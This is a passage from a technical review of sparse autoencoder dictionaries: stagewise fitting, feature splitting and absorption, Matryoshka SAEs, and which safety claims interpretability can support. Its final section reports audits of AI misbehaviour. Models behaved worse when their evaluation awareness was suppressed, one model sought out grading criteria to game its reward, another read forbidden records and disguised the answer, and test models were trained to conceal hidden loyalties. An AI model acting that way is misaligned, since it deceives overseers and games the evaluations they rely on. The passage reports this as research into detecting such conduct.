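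where $A_{\text{biased}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy, $A_{\text{ablated}}$ is its accuracy without the 20 features, and $A_{\text{balanced}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. A score of 1 means that removing the features repaired all the damage, and a negative score means that it made the classifier worse.

| Model and SAE | Professor or nurse | Architect or journalist | Surgeon or psychologist | Attorney or teacher |
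|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, expanded | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| Pythia-70M, boosting | 0.066 | 0.013 | 0.045 | 0.029 |
| Pythia-160M, expanded | 0.559 | 0.703 | 0.729 | 0.358 |
| Pythia-160M, boosting | 0.778 | 0.802 | 0.746 | 0.341 |
| Gemma-2-2B, expanded | 0.154 | −0.339 | 0.291 | −0.252 |
| Gemma-2-2B, boosting | 0.594 | −0.528 | 0.415 | 0.237 |

Boosting scored higher in ten of the twelve comparisons, and in three of them the confidence intervals did not overlap. But on Pythia-70M, neither method repaired more than 7% of the damage. Bagging did worst on that model, probably because a bagged ensemble contains several copies of each gender feature, so removing 20 features leaves some copies in place. By the same reasoning, boosting's better scores are weak evidence that its stages do not simply repeat each other.

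None of these tests shows which features produced a score, and Korznikov and colleagues' random baselines scored nearly as well as trained SAEs on similar tasks.

### What the first stage leaves behind

Later stages can find new features only if the residual contains some. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the residuals of SAEs that other researchers had trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A linear map from the original activation predicted between 15% and 72% of the residual's variance, depending on the SAE.

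Engels and colleagues then trained new SAEs separately on the predictable and unpredictable parts of the residuals from an SAE with about 16,000 atoms on Gemma-2-9B. This is a second stage with a filtered target. The new SAE for the unpredictable part had a higher reconstruction loss, and its features were harder to interpret. As the original SAE grew with L0 fixed, the unpredictable part also stayed about the same size in the middle layers. Engels and colleagues suggest that the features a larger SAE would learn are mostly in the predictable part.

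A second stage may therefore find many of the features that a larger dictionary would have learned, while later stages fit a residual that contains fewer of them. The boosted SAEs still reduced the error to almost nothing, but each stage added active features, so their L0 was not fixed. Very high explained variance after eight stages could come from finding more features or from using many atoms to fit structure that is not sparse.

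### A second SAE for a new kind of text

Stagewise fitting has a more practical use in improving an existing SAE that handles some texts badly. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) froze an SAE trained on general web text and trained a small second SAE on the first one's errors in a new domain, a method they call SAE Boost. The second SAE has 1,024 atoms, about five of them active at a time. It learns to predict the residual, but its encoder takes the original activation as input, unlike the later stages in the ensembling experiment. After training, fixed thresholds replace the batch-based selection rule, so the two SAEs together are an ordinary one-pass SAE.

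On the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, adding a second SAE raised explained variance on Russian text from 0.455 to 0.725, and on chemistry text from 0.571 to 0.716. It changed reconstruction of general text by less than 1%. However, second SAEs trained on fewer than 100 million tokens reduced explained variance on general text by up to 31%.

Koriagin and colleagues compared several ways of adapting the SAE to United Nations debates. The extended SAE keeps the old atoms frozen while 1,024 new ones train, and old and new atoms share one limit on how many can be active at once. Stitching fine-tunes a copy of the SAE and inserts the 1,024 features that changed most into the original. Full fine-tuning updates every atom.

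| Method | Explained variance, debates | L0, debates | Explained variance, general text | L0, general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.695 | 56 | 0.719 | 50 |
| SAE Boost | 0.774 | 61 | 0.719 | 50 |
| Extended SAE, random start | 0.774 | 64 | 0.716 | 52 |
| Stitching | 0.703 | 57 | 0.719 | 50 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.850 | 50 | 0.515 | 81 |

SAE Boost and the extended SAE explained the same share of variance on the debates, but they learned different atoms. The new atoms from SAE Boost were less similar to the old dictionary. Both methods freeze the old atoms before training the new ones, so the order of fitting is the same. A likely cause of the difference is how each method shares out the limit on active features. Without a comparison between seeds, we can't tell how much the new atoms would vary anyway.

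The full fine-tuning result shows the advantage of freezing, but it doesn't isolate the effect of order. Fine-tuning used only debates, so training did nothing to keep the old atoms working on general text. A joint SAE trained on both kinds of text from the start would be the relevant comparison.

Koriagin and colleagues trained separate additions for chemistry, Russian and the debates, each on the errors of the same original SAE, and then used all three together. Explained variance fell only from 0.774 to 0.770 on the debates and from 0.725 to 0.714 on Russian, so the additions interfere little with one another. However, none of them was trained on the errors that remained after another had been added, so the experiment does not test whether the order of the additions matters.

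### Other models trained in sequence

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, compared sequential and joint training of an SAE with 50,000 atoms and a second component that predicts the SAE's error from its feature activations and their products. When Claflin trained the SAE first, the second component reduced the error by 23%. When Claflin trained both together, the error was 41% lower than that of an SAE alone.

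The two percentages have different baselines, so we can't attribute the difference between them to training order. The sequential version started from an SAE restricted to its 250 most active features and cut the error from 0.367 to 0.281. The joint version allowed 1,024 active features and had an error of 0.162, compared with 0.275 for the SAE alone.

The second component is also not a second dictionary in the usual sense. About 95% of its correction in the sequential version was linear, meaning that it added a vector $w_i$ for each active feature in proportion to the feature's activity $f_i$. If both components use the same activities, the result is

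$$f_i d_i + f_i w_i = f_i(d_i + w_i),$$

which is the same as moving the feature's atom. Most of the sequential improvement could therefore come from adjusting the old atoms, not from finding something they had missed.

*ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) also uses residuals, but between layers of a model. It predicts a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's with a linear map and an offset, then trains the later layer's SAE only on the prediction error. On Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained less of the original variance than ordinary ones (0.780 to 0.864, against 0.823 to 0.902), but the atoms within each dictionary were less similar to one another. When SAEs replaced four layers at once, each using activations from the unmodified model, the model's predictions were also better with these SAEs than with ordinary ones. Subtracting part of the signal first can thus improve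 a dictionary for some purposes. However, *ReSAE* follows the order of the network's layers, so it does not test the order in which atoms for a single layer should be learned.

### An experiment that would settle the question

As of December 2026, no published study appears to compare atoms from stagewise and joint dictionaries using the variation between seeds as a baseline. Wang and colleagues tested a related idea on artificial data with 100 true features in 80 dimensions. They used an objective that ranks the atoms, and froze one more atom at regular intervals while the others kept training. The average cosine similarity with the true features was 0.81, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary TopK SAE. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of ranking from that of freezing, and they did not freeze atoms in their experiments on Gemma-2-2B.

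As a first step, Gadgil and colleagues could match their existing dictionaries across procedures, without training new ones. They have five boosted and five expanded dictionaries for each of three models, which gives 25 pairs per model. But the expanded dictionaries agree so little with each other that low agreement with the boosted ones would be hard to interpret.

A better experiment could start from the 96 joint SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms and 64 active features. The new runs would use the same activations and the same TopK rule:

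1. Train ten stagewise dictionaries, each with two stages of 8,192 atoms and 32 active features per stage.
2. Train the same two-stage network ten more times with both stages learning at once.
3. Use a different seed for every run and save each dictionary at several points in training.
4. Match every pair of dictionaries, both within each procedure and between procedures.

The networks in steps 1 and 2 have the same encoders and the same limits on active features, so any difference between them would have to come from freezing one stage before training the next. Comparing step 2 with the ordinary joint SAEs would show how much the two-stage design matters by itself.

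Saving dictionaries at several points in training matters because the overlap between runs depends on how long they train. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), the share of atoms with a cosine above 0.9 between runs with different seeds rose during training to about 20% after 200 million activations. The share fell to 30% for two runs with the same starting weights but a different data order. Short training therefore understates the overlap between independent runs and overstates it for runs with a shared start.

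The main result would be a comparison of three averages: the overlap $S_{JJ}$ between joint runs, $S_{SS}$ between stagewise runs, and $S_{JS}$ between one of each. Suppose there is a fixed list of possible features, and that feature $i$ appears in a joint run with probability $p_i$ and in a stagewise run with probability $q_i$. For independent runs with $K$ features each, the expected values satisfy

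$$\frac{S_{JJ} + S_{SS}}{2} - S_{JS} = \frac{1}{2K}\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2.$$

The difference is zero only if every feature is equally likely under both procedures. For example, if joint runs always find features 1 to 50 and stagewise runs always find 26 to 75, both procedures are perfectly reproducible, the overlap between them is 0.5, and the difference is also 0.5. A test of whether a difference could be due to chance should shuffle the labels of whole runs, because pairs that share a run are not independent.

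Researchers should calculate this difference in three ways. First, they could compare individual atoms using Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule. Second, for atoms without a match, they could compare the subspaces of small groups, using random groups of the same size as a baseline. Third, they could compare function, using the removal test that *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* recommends. If only the atoms differ, fitting order changes how the dictionary describes a subspace, but if function differs too, the order changes what researchers would conclude about the model.

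Swapping the stages would test order more directly. The researchers would freeze the atoms from stage two, train a new dictionary on what those atoms leave unexplained, and check whether the original stage-one atoms return. But passing this test would not show that the atoms are correct. In the earlier example with two true features, freezing the two difference directions leaves only residuals along the diagonal, so the next stage learns the diagonal again and produces the same dictionary, which contains neither true feature.

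The last step would be to unfreeze the stagewise dictionaries and train all their atoms together. As a control, the networks from step 2 would continue training for the same number of tokens. If the stagewise dictionaries become as similar to the jointly trained ones as the jointly trained ones are to each other, freezing caused the difference and a short refit can undo it. If they remain different at a similar loss, the first stage has led training to a different solution, and researchers would need evidence other than reconstruction to choose between the two.

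## What changes when the dictionary is enlarged

A larger dictionary can add features that a smaller one missed, but it also divides up information that the smaller one already contained. Much of this is due to the sparsity objective, because with more atoms available, a different description of the same activations often satisfies that objective better. Researchers therefore cannot count on completing the list of features by enlarging the dictionary.

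### Why sparsity rewards splitting, absorption and composition

The standard example of feature splitting involves base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Leask and colleagues report that Bricken and colleagues found one base64 feature in a small dictionary and three in a larger one, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Splitting lets an SAE reduce its error without activating more features. Suppose the activations for the three kinds of text each point 30° away from the broad atom. That atom then leaves a quarter of their squared length unexplained. Three narrow atoms, each aligned with one kind of text, leave none of it unexplained, and only one has to be active at a time.

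Absorption leaves the general feature in place, but the feature stops firing on some of the cases it should cover. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 atoms had a feature for female words that fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 atoms, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate "Lily" feature fired instead. Someone reading the larger dictionary could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat "Lily" as a female name.

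Composition merges independent features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six atoms can represent a blue square with "blue" and "square", while a dictionary of nine can give every combination its own atom. A "blue square" atom needs less total activity than the two separate atoms, as in the labrador example, and uses one active feature instead of two. Ten colours and ten shapes would need 100 combined atoms instead of 20 separate ones, so only a large dictionary has room for them.

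*C2R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) attributes splitting and absorption to the way the usual sparsity rules score each input separately. The objective therefore doesn't reward an SAE for representing a concept with the same atom every time it occurs.

### Stitching a larger dictionary into a smaller one

To separate new information from redivided information, Leask and colleagues stitched together SAEs of neighbouring sizes. They used their eight GPT-2 SAEs, all trained on layer 8, and two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 atoms. From the smallest GPT-2 SAE to the largest, the reconstruction error falls from 2.72 to 1.14, while L0 stays between 35 and 44. Stitching works as follows:

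1. For each atom in the larger SAE, find its highest cosine similarity with any atom in the smaller one.
2. Label the feature "novel" if this value is below a threshold and "reconstruction" if it is above. The threshold is 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma.
3. Add the novel features to the smaller SAE one at a time, and measure the change in error.
4. Link each reconstruction feature to every feature of the smaller SAE that it resembles above the threshold. For each linked group, remove the members from the smaller SAE and insert those from the larger one.

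For example, the 1,536-atom SAE has a feature for "make sure" whose closest match in the 768-atom SAE has a cosine similarity of only 0.35. On inputs where this feature is active, the smaller SAE's error rises by 0.59 and the larger SAE's by 0.29.

Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, report what happened when they added each of the 1,536 features to the smaller SAE separately:

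| Highest cosine with the smaller SAE | Features that lower the error | Features that raise the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or below (novel) | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 (reconstruction) | 281 | 598 |

Adding all 657 novel features together reduced the error by almost 10%, so the smaller SAE was missing information, not just describing it coarsely. The swaps in step 4 mainly make the description sparser. Almost all of them lower L0, though most raise the error slightly when made alone. Together they must reduce the error, because adding the novel features only lowers it to about 2.45, and the process ends close to the larger SAE, whose error is 2.22.

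### What depends on the threshold

Bussmann and Leask call the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrary, but a short calculation shows why it works fairly well for GPT-2. Suppose an input consists of a larger-SAE atom $d$ at strength $a$, and the smaller SAE already approximates it with an atom at cosine $c$. The best approximation leaves a residual whose component along $d$ is $a(1-c^2)$. Adding the new feature at strength $a$ then changes the squared error by

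$$a^2 - 2a \cdot a(1-c^2) = a^2(2c^2 - 1),$$

which is negative only if $c$ is below $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. If the smaller SAE instead uses three atoms at right angles to each other, each at cosine $c$ with $d$, the limit falls to 0.41. This may be one reason why a lower threshold suited the Gemma SAEs.

The threshold strongly affects how much of the larger dictionary counts as new. By cosine, 657 of the 1,536 features (43%) are novel, but 909 (59%) add something when judged by their effect on the error. The cosine rule can also count a feature as novel when it contains nothing new. A "blue square" atom has a cosine of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square", just enough to count as a reconstruction feature, but an equal mixture of three features has a cosine of 0.58 with each and would count as novel. Such mixtures should raise the error if the smaller SAE already represents their parts.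 Only 29 novel features raised it, which suggests that such mixtures are rare at this size.

When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size from separate runs, 94% of features had a match above 0.7, allowing several features to share a match. So about 6% would look novel even without enlarging the dictionary, far fewer than the 43% found after doubling it. The exact threshold affects what fraction of a large SAE counts as new, but not the conclusion that small SAEs are incomplete.

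### Taking "Einstein" apart

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no feature divides into smaller ones. To test atomicity, they trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the atoms of another SAE instead of on activations. It learned 2,304 meta-atoms from the 49,152 atoms of a GPT-2 SAE and used about four meta-atoms to rebuild each atom.

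The atom for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-atoms for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The atom for the Android operating system decomposed into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. For 1,000 atoms, a language model was given only the descriptions of the active meta-atoms and had to pick the right atom from five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-atoms resembled the atoms of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing each meta-atom with the most similar atom from that SAE and retraining the encoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

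Large SAEs therefore contain many atoms built partly from directions that smaller SAEs treat as features. This does not show that the network itself assembles "Einstein" from these parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms, and it was trained with the same kind of sparsity objective, so its meta-atoms may not be atomic either. The network may also have a use for "Einstein" as a single unit. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) accepts that such an atom may be a good use of a dictionary element and worries more about atoms that mix unrelated concepts.

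How far atoms decompose also depends on how researchers train the dictionary. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the atoms of a BatchTopK SAE but only 42% of the variance in those of a Matryoshka SAE of the same size.

### Joint training with nested losses

The nested losses of a Matryoshka SAE can help keep general features intact. For a set $\mathcal M$ of increasing sizes, the loss (leaving out the term for dead atoms) is

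$$L = \sum_{m \in \mathcal M} \Big\lVert x - b_{dec} - \sum_{i \le m} f_i(x)\,d_i \Big\rVert^2.$$

In the earlier labrador example, "dog" is (1, 0) and a labrador is (1, 1). Suppose the "dog" atom is in the first group and a more specific atom is in the second. If "dog" does not fire on labradors, the first group reconstructs nothing and its error is 2, compared with 1 if "dog" fires. The full dictionary can reconstruct the labrador exactly either way, so the nested loss favours the version without absorption. But the first group must reconstruct labradors without the more specific atom, so its "dog" atom may tilt towards "labrador", as it would in a separately fitted first stage.

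*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* tests Matryoshka SAEs on a tree of general and specific features in 20 dimensions. In an ordinary SAE, general features stopped firing when their specific features fired. The Matryoshka SAE kept the general features active and recovered the true directions almost exactly. This result may not be robust, since two of the four Matryoshka runs shown in *From Flat to Hierarchical* failed on a similar tree.

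The Matryoshka SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B had 65,536 atoms in five nested groups, the smallest with 2,048. The absorption rate measures how often a general feature, here one for the first letter of a word, fails to fire because a more specific feature has replaced it. With 40 active features, the rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one feature per letter on average, and the BatchTopK SAE needed three. However, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the BatchTopK SAE, and took about 50% longer to train. As the dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 atoms, most scores held steady or improved for Matryoshka SAEs, while those of other designs often got worse. Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage on models trained to play chess and Othello.

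In the paper's normal design, the losses of the larger groups also adjust the atoms in the smaller ones. In a control experiment, the researchers blocked this influence, so that each group learned only from what the groups before it had left unexplained. This is stagewise fitting with all the stages running at the same time. The resulting SAE showed less absorption when few features were active, but it did worse at preserving the model's predictions, detecting concepts with single features and removing bias. Letting later atoms revise earlier ones therefore affects what a dictionary is good for. The comparison used benchmark scores and didn't match atoms between the two dictionaries, so it doesn't show how many features changed.

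### Sorting atoms after training

Researchers can also order an SAE's atoms after training, because rearranging them leaves every reconstruction unchanged. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) sorted the atoms by mean squared activation and kept only the first part of the list. They wanted a progressive code, which gets gradually less accurate as it gets shorter, so that one large SAE could replace several of different sizes.

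On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations better than sorted TopK SAEs at every length, but the sorted TopK SAEs' features were easier to interpret. Within the Matryoshka SAE, the score for predicting a feature's activity from its description fell from 0.74 for the innermost group to 0.57 for the whole dictionary.

The first 16,000 atoms of a sorted 65,000-atom SAE also reconstructed activations better than a 16,000-atom SAE trained from scratch. This suggests that a large dictionary's most active atoms can still serve as a small dictionary. But the first 16,000 atoms of a 32,000-atom SAE did even better. Peter and Søgaard attribute this to splitting. When a large SAE divides a broad feature into many narrow ones, a small subset of its atoms can't include them all.

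### How consistent an ordered dictionary is

Wang and colleagues take nesting to its limit by treating every atom as its own group. They measure orderedness by matching the atoms of two runs and computing the rank correlation between their positions. A value of 1 means that matched atoms appear in the same order in both runs.

On the artificial data where ordered SAEs recovered the true features well, their matched atoms from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.57 for an ordinary SAE. This gain largely disappeared on a second artificial dataset, where ordered SAEs were about as consistent as TopK and Matryoshka SAEs and had a higher reconstruction error.

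On Gemma-2-2B, orderedness reached almost 0.8, the highest of the designs tested, but average similarity across the whole dictionary was lower than for Matryoshka SAEs. Only the early features became more reproducible. The advantage over a Matryoshka SAE with randomly drawn group sizes disappeared between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 of the 4,096 atoms. On the smaller model Pythia-70M, it disappeared after the first 128 or so atoms.

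Two ordered SAEs trained from the same seed on different text collections had an orderedness of nearly 1 and an average cosine of 0.8. Wang and colleagues suspect that the late atoms had barely moved from their shared starting points. An order can therefore look reproducible even where training has had little effect on the atoms.

### Whether the order belongs to the model

An order that recurs across seeds could reflect a hierarchy in the network, but the objective and the statistics of the text could also produce it. Nested losses put atoms that remove a lot of error first, which favours common and strong features. "Punctuation" is more common than "comma", so ordering these two by how much error they remove resembles ordering them by generality. But a common, specific feature could still come before a rare, general one. Principal components also come in a reproducible order, and in the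 two-feature example neither component was a true feature.

The hierarchy also varies with the researchers' choices. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, three groups gave less protection against absorption than five. Ten groups gave slightly more protection than five but preserved the model's predictions much less well. Wang and colleagues warn that if the imposed order is wrong, the objective can suppress equally valid alternative descriptions.

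The tree experiments show that nested training can recover an existing hierarchy, but not whether it would avoid producing one where none exists. Researchers could test this with artificial features that differ in frequency but not in generality. On a language model, they could change the group sizes and check whether the same pairs of general and specific features remain. They could then remove the general feature and see whether the model loses the general concept. Until such tests are done, a feature's position in the dictionary is evidence of how useful it is for reconstruction, but only weak evidence of how the network itself is organized.

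### Penalties against splitting and blending

Two methods from 2026 try to improve features without imposing an order. Jin and colleagues add a penalty that looks across a whole batch of inputs. Let $z_i$ be the list of feature $i$'s activities over the batch, and let $\rho$ be the cosine between its atom and the nearest other atom $j$, or zero if that cosine is negative. The penalty for the pair is

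$$\rho^2\big(\lVert z_i\rVert + \lVert z_j\rVert\big).$$

Consider a batch of 100 dogs, 20 of them labradors. With separate "dog" and "labrador" features, both at strength 1, the total activity is 120. Full absorption lowers it to about 108, so an ordinary sparsity penalty favors absorption. Adding up each feature's norm across the batch instead gives √100 + √20 ≈ 14.5 for the separate features and √80 + √40 ≈ 15.3 after absorption, which favors keeping them separate. The separate atoms are also at right angles, so $\rho$ is zero and they incur no penalty. The paper's guarantee requires a condition on the features' strengths and frequencies, which held for 88% of the absorption pairs that Jin and colleagues checked.

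The SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B had 65,536 atoms and 100 active features, with five seeds for each design. One of the alternatives, OrtSAE, penalizes similar atoms directly.

| SAE | Match with the model's output | Average highest cosine between atoms | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.962 | 0.33 | 0.191 |
| Matryoshka | 0.960 | 0.19 | 0.036 |
| OrtSAE | 0.962 | 0.10 | 0.082 |
| C2R | 0.963 | 0.10 | 0.066 |

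The penalty cut absorption by about two thirds without harming the model's output. The Matryoshka SAEs had a lower absorption rate, although Jin and colleagues describe their own method as the best on this measure. They use "consistency" to mean how one SAE treats different inputs, so these results don't show whether separate runs learn the same features.

Levinson turns the meta-SAE into part of the training. A small meta-SAE repeatedly tries to rebuild the main SAE's atoms, and the main SAE pays a penalty for each atom $d_i$ that is easy to rebuild:

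$$p_i = \exp\!\big(-\lVert d_i - \hat d_i\rVert^2/\sigma^2\big),$$

where $\hat d_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction and $\sigma$ sets how close it must be to count. On GPT-2 Large, the best setting reduced the average correlation between features' firing by 7.5% and raised an automated interpretability score from 0.230 to 0.248. The reconstruction error rose by 9.3%.

The 7.5% reduction in average correlation is relative to a single ordinary SAE, which averaged 0.00227. Four other ordinary SAEs averaged about 0.00215, and the reduction relative to them is only about 2%. The interpretability gain is also uneven, since only 51.6% of matched features scored higher.

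Levinson's success cases show how hard it is to tell a repair from a split. The ordinary SAE had one feature for the word "too", and the new one had separate features for "too hot" and "me too". The new SAE also divided "let" into three features, for suggestions, changes of topic and permission. The penalty has repaired a blend if the network represents these uses separately, but if the network also has a general representation of "let", the penalty has split it. We can't tell which happened from the dictionaries alone.

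### Features that form a continuous curve

Splitting may have no natural end if a feature takes a continuous range of values. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points around a circle. With more atoms, each atom covered a shorter arc and the loss kept falling slightly, until dozens of atoms represented the circle. They call such multi-dimensional features manifolds, and ask whether common ones could take up atoms that would otherwise represent rarer features.

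Their model treats training as a budget. Feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ of the $N$ atoms, which leaves a loss of $L(n_i)$. The best allocation minimizes $\sum_i p_i L(n_i)$. Suppose frequencies fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$. At the optimum, one more atom must be worth the same everywhere, which gives

$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

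If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of atoms. If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, the most common manifolds keep a fixed share of the atoms as the dictionary grows, and the number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as large finds about five times as many features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million atoms found only 3 million features because a single very common manifold took up so many of the atoms.

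It is unclear whether real SAEs behave this way. The gradual improvement occurred for hollow spheres, where every point has the same length. When Michaud and colleagues let the length vary, as they expect it to in real networks, the loss levelled off at about two atoms per dimension. These atoms probably form an ordinary set of axes, with one atom for the positive direction of each axis and one for the negative.

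Estimates of $\alpha$ don't settle the question either. Michaud and colleagues found that feature frequencies in Gemma Scope SAEs fall with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and interpreted these as an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula gives a slope of $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative. Peter and Søgaard measured slopes of −1.00 to −1.20 in their TopK SAEs, which would put $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.2. Splitting and absorption also change the frequencies of fitted features, so these may differ from the frequencies of the network's own features.

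The geometry of the Gemma Scope atoms is some evidence against tiling. Atoms that cover neighbouring parts of a curve should be nearly parallel, but few of these atoms had very close neighbours. When Michaud and colleagues examined the closest pairs in one SAE, each atom's neighbour was dead.

The days of the week may be a milder case. In the discussion under Bussmann and Leask's post, the researchers report that a weekday feature in the 768-atom SAE became several features in the 49,152-atom SAE, some for individual days and some covering several days. The broad atom was close to the average of the narrow ones. A commenter suggested checking whether the narrow features are active together. If they seldom are, they are alternatives within a category, and if they often are, they may be coordinates for a shared subspace.

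### Growing a dictionary instead of retraining it

Bussmann and Leask also used stitching to grow a small dictionary into a larger one, which they called Frankenstein's SAE. They began with the 768-atom SAE and went through the larger ones in order of size, adding each feature whose cosine similarity with every atom collected so far was below 0.7. They then kept the encoder directions fixed and retrained the decoder on 100 million tokens.

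The enlarged dictionary, with 40,214 atoms, reconstructed activations better than the ordinary SAE with 98,304, but it also used many more active features. A version with 10,485 atoms had an L0 of about 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288. Weakening an ordinary SAE's sparsity penalty would also lower its error, so the comparison doesn't show that growing a dictionary is better than retraining.

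The procedure depends on order by construction. In the base64 example, each narrow atom has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the broad one. If we start from the small SAE, the broad atom enters first and blocks the three narrow ones, whereas if we started from the large SAE, the narrow atoms would enter first and block the broad one. The two dictionaries would contain different base64 features even though they were built from the same SAEs with the same rule.

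Retraining from scratch removes this dependence on history but lets broad features disappear. Freezing the old atoms preserves them, including any that are mixtures. Koriagin and colleagues froze the old atoms in their extended SAE, but they did this to adapt to new text, not to compare growing with retraining. A warm start, in which the old atoms can still move, is a compromise. Bussmann and Leask mention tentative experiments in which stitched dictionaries seemed to be good starting points for full retraining.

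A fair comparison would use frozen, warm-started and retrained dictionaries with the same final size, L0 and total training. It would also need a baseline for the share of old features that survive when the new dictionary inherits nothing from the old one. In Peng and colleagues' separately trained SAEs, that share was about 70% for dictionaries of 4,096 atoms. If a warm-started dictionary kept only about the same share of its old atoms, growing it would have preserved no more than retraining does. If it kept many more, researchers would still have to check whether those atoms had moved during training.

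## Which safety claims can rest on a dictionary that depends on how it was fitted

Some safety claims need only one useful direction from a dictionary. Researchers can test that direction on the model itself, so the claim can still hold if the dictionary changes. A claim that a model contains nothing dangerous is much easier to overturn, because another dictionary may contain a feature that this one lacks.

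### The hope of listing every feature

The most ambitious claims cover everything a model might do. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives "a model will never lie" as an example of what safety researchers would like to establish. Ordinary tests can't establish this, because they measure average behaviour on chosen inputs and the claim also covers untested inputs.

Olah suggests that a complete set of features would let researchers check them one by one. Elhage and colleagues had made the same argument a year earlier, hoping that such a list would help show that certain harmful circuits do not exist. A list of features is far shorter than a list of situations, since just 100 features that can each be on or off allow about 10³⁰ combinations. Researchers would still have to work out how the features interact, and Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

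Paulo and Belrose point out that this hope assumes both that a network has one objective decomposition into features and that SAEs can find it. Their results with different seeds are evidence against the second assumption but don't settle the first, since a unique decomposition could exist even if SAEs miss it.

### How recent audits used dictionary features

Developers have since used SAE features for more limited purposes. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes what the company believes was the first pre-release audit of a leading language model's internals. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot saved partway through the later stages of training. After checking that the SAE also worked on other snapshots, they looked for the features whose activity rose most between an early snapshot and the final model.

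Several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had risen most on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. This suggested that the model increasingly represented these tests as artificial, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test may behave better than in real use.

To test whether these features affected behaviour, the researchers used 100 scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence. The unmodified model mentioned that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time and never took the harmful action. The researchers steered the model away from ten SAE features and four other vectors, one at a time. In every case the model mentioned tests less often, and in some it also took harmful actions more often, at most 8–9% of the time. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on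 evaluation awareness.

Two checks support this conclusion. The researchers made each of the four other vectors without an SAE, by subtracting the model's activation on one prompt from its activation on a contrasting prompt, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They also steered against ten random SAE features at the same strength, which produced no harmful actions.

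Both checks have limits. If ten random features have no effect, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of all features would have one. The researchers also chose some of the SAE features for their similarity to the contrastive vectors, so the two sets were not fully independent. The four features they found by comparing snapshots are better evidence. One of these, for fake or suspicious content, also increased several kinds of concerning behaviour in longer automated audits, as did the contrastive vector for fictional scenarios.

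The same comparison found features that had become less active. One responded to "mystical" and often harmful AI personas, and another to jailbreak attempts that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic took their decline as a sign that the model's alignment had really improved. The steering experiments did not include these two features, so the support for this conclusion is less direct. However, the early snapshot misbehaved slightly more often than the final model, which is consistent with a real improvement.

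The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes how Anthropic used SAE features to search training transcripts for deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). The search flagged one transcript because a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model was looking through its file system for the grading criteria. The commands in the transcript confirmed that the model had done this.

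The researchers also examined a rare case of concealment. An early version of the model was told not to read certain database records, but an overly broad search returned the answer to its task. The model submitted this answer and widened the confidence interval to make the answer look less suspicious. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active at the time. An activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe activations in words, produced a similar description. The model had also written that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so the features supported a conclusion that readers could have reached from the text.

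In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools on 56 models. They had trained each model to have one of 14 behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation, and not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Adding SAE features gave little benefit on any type of model. The best tool, which used another model to write many pieces of text for the audited model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%.

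### Four kinds of claim

These audits made claims that require different things from a dictionary:

| Claim | Example | What the dictionary must supply | How to test the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
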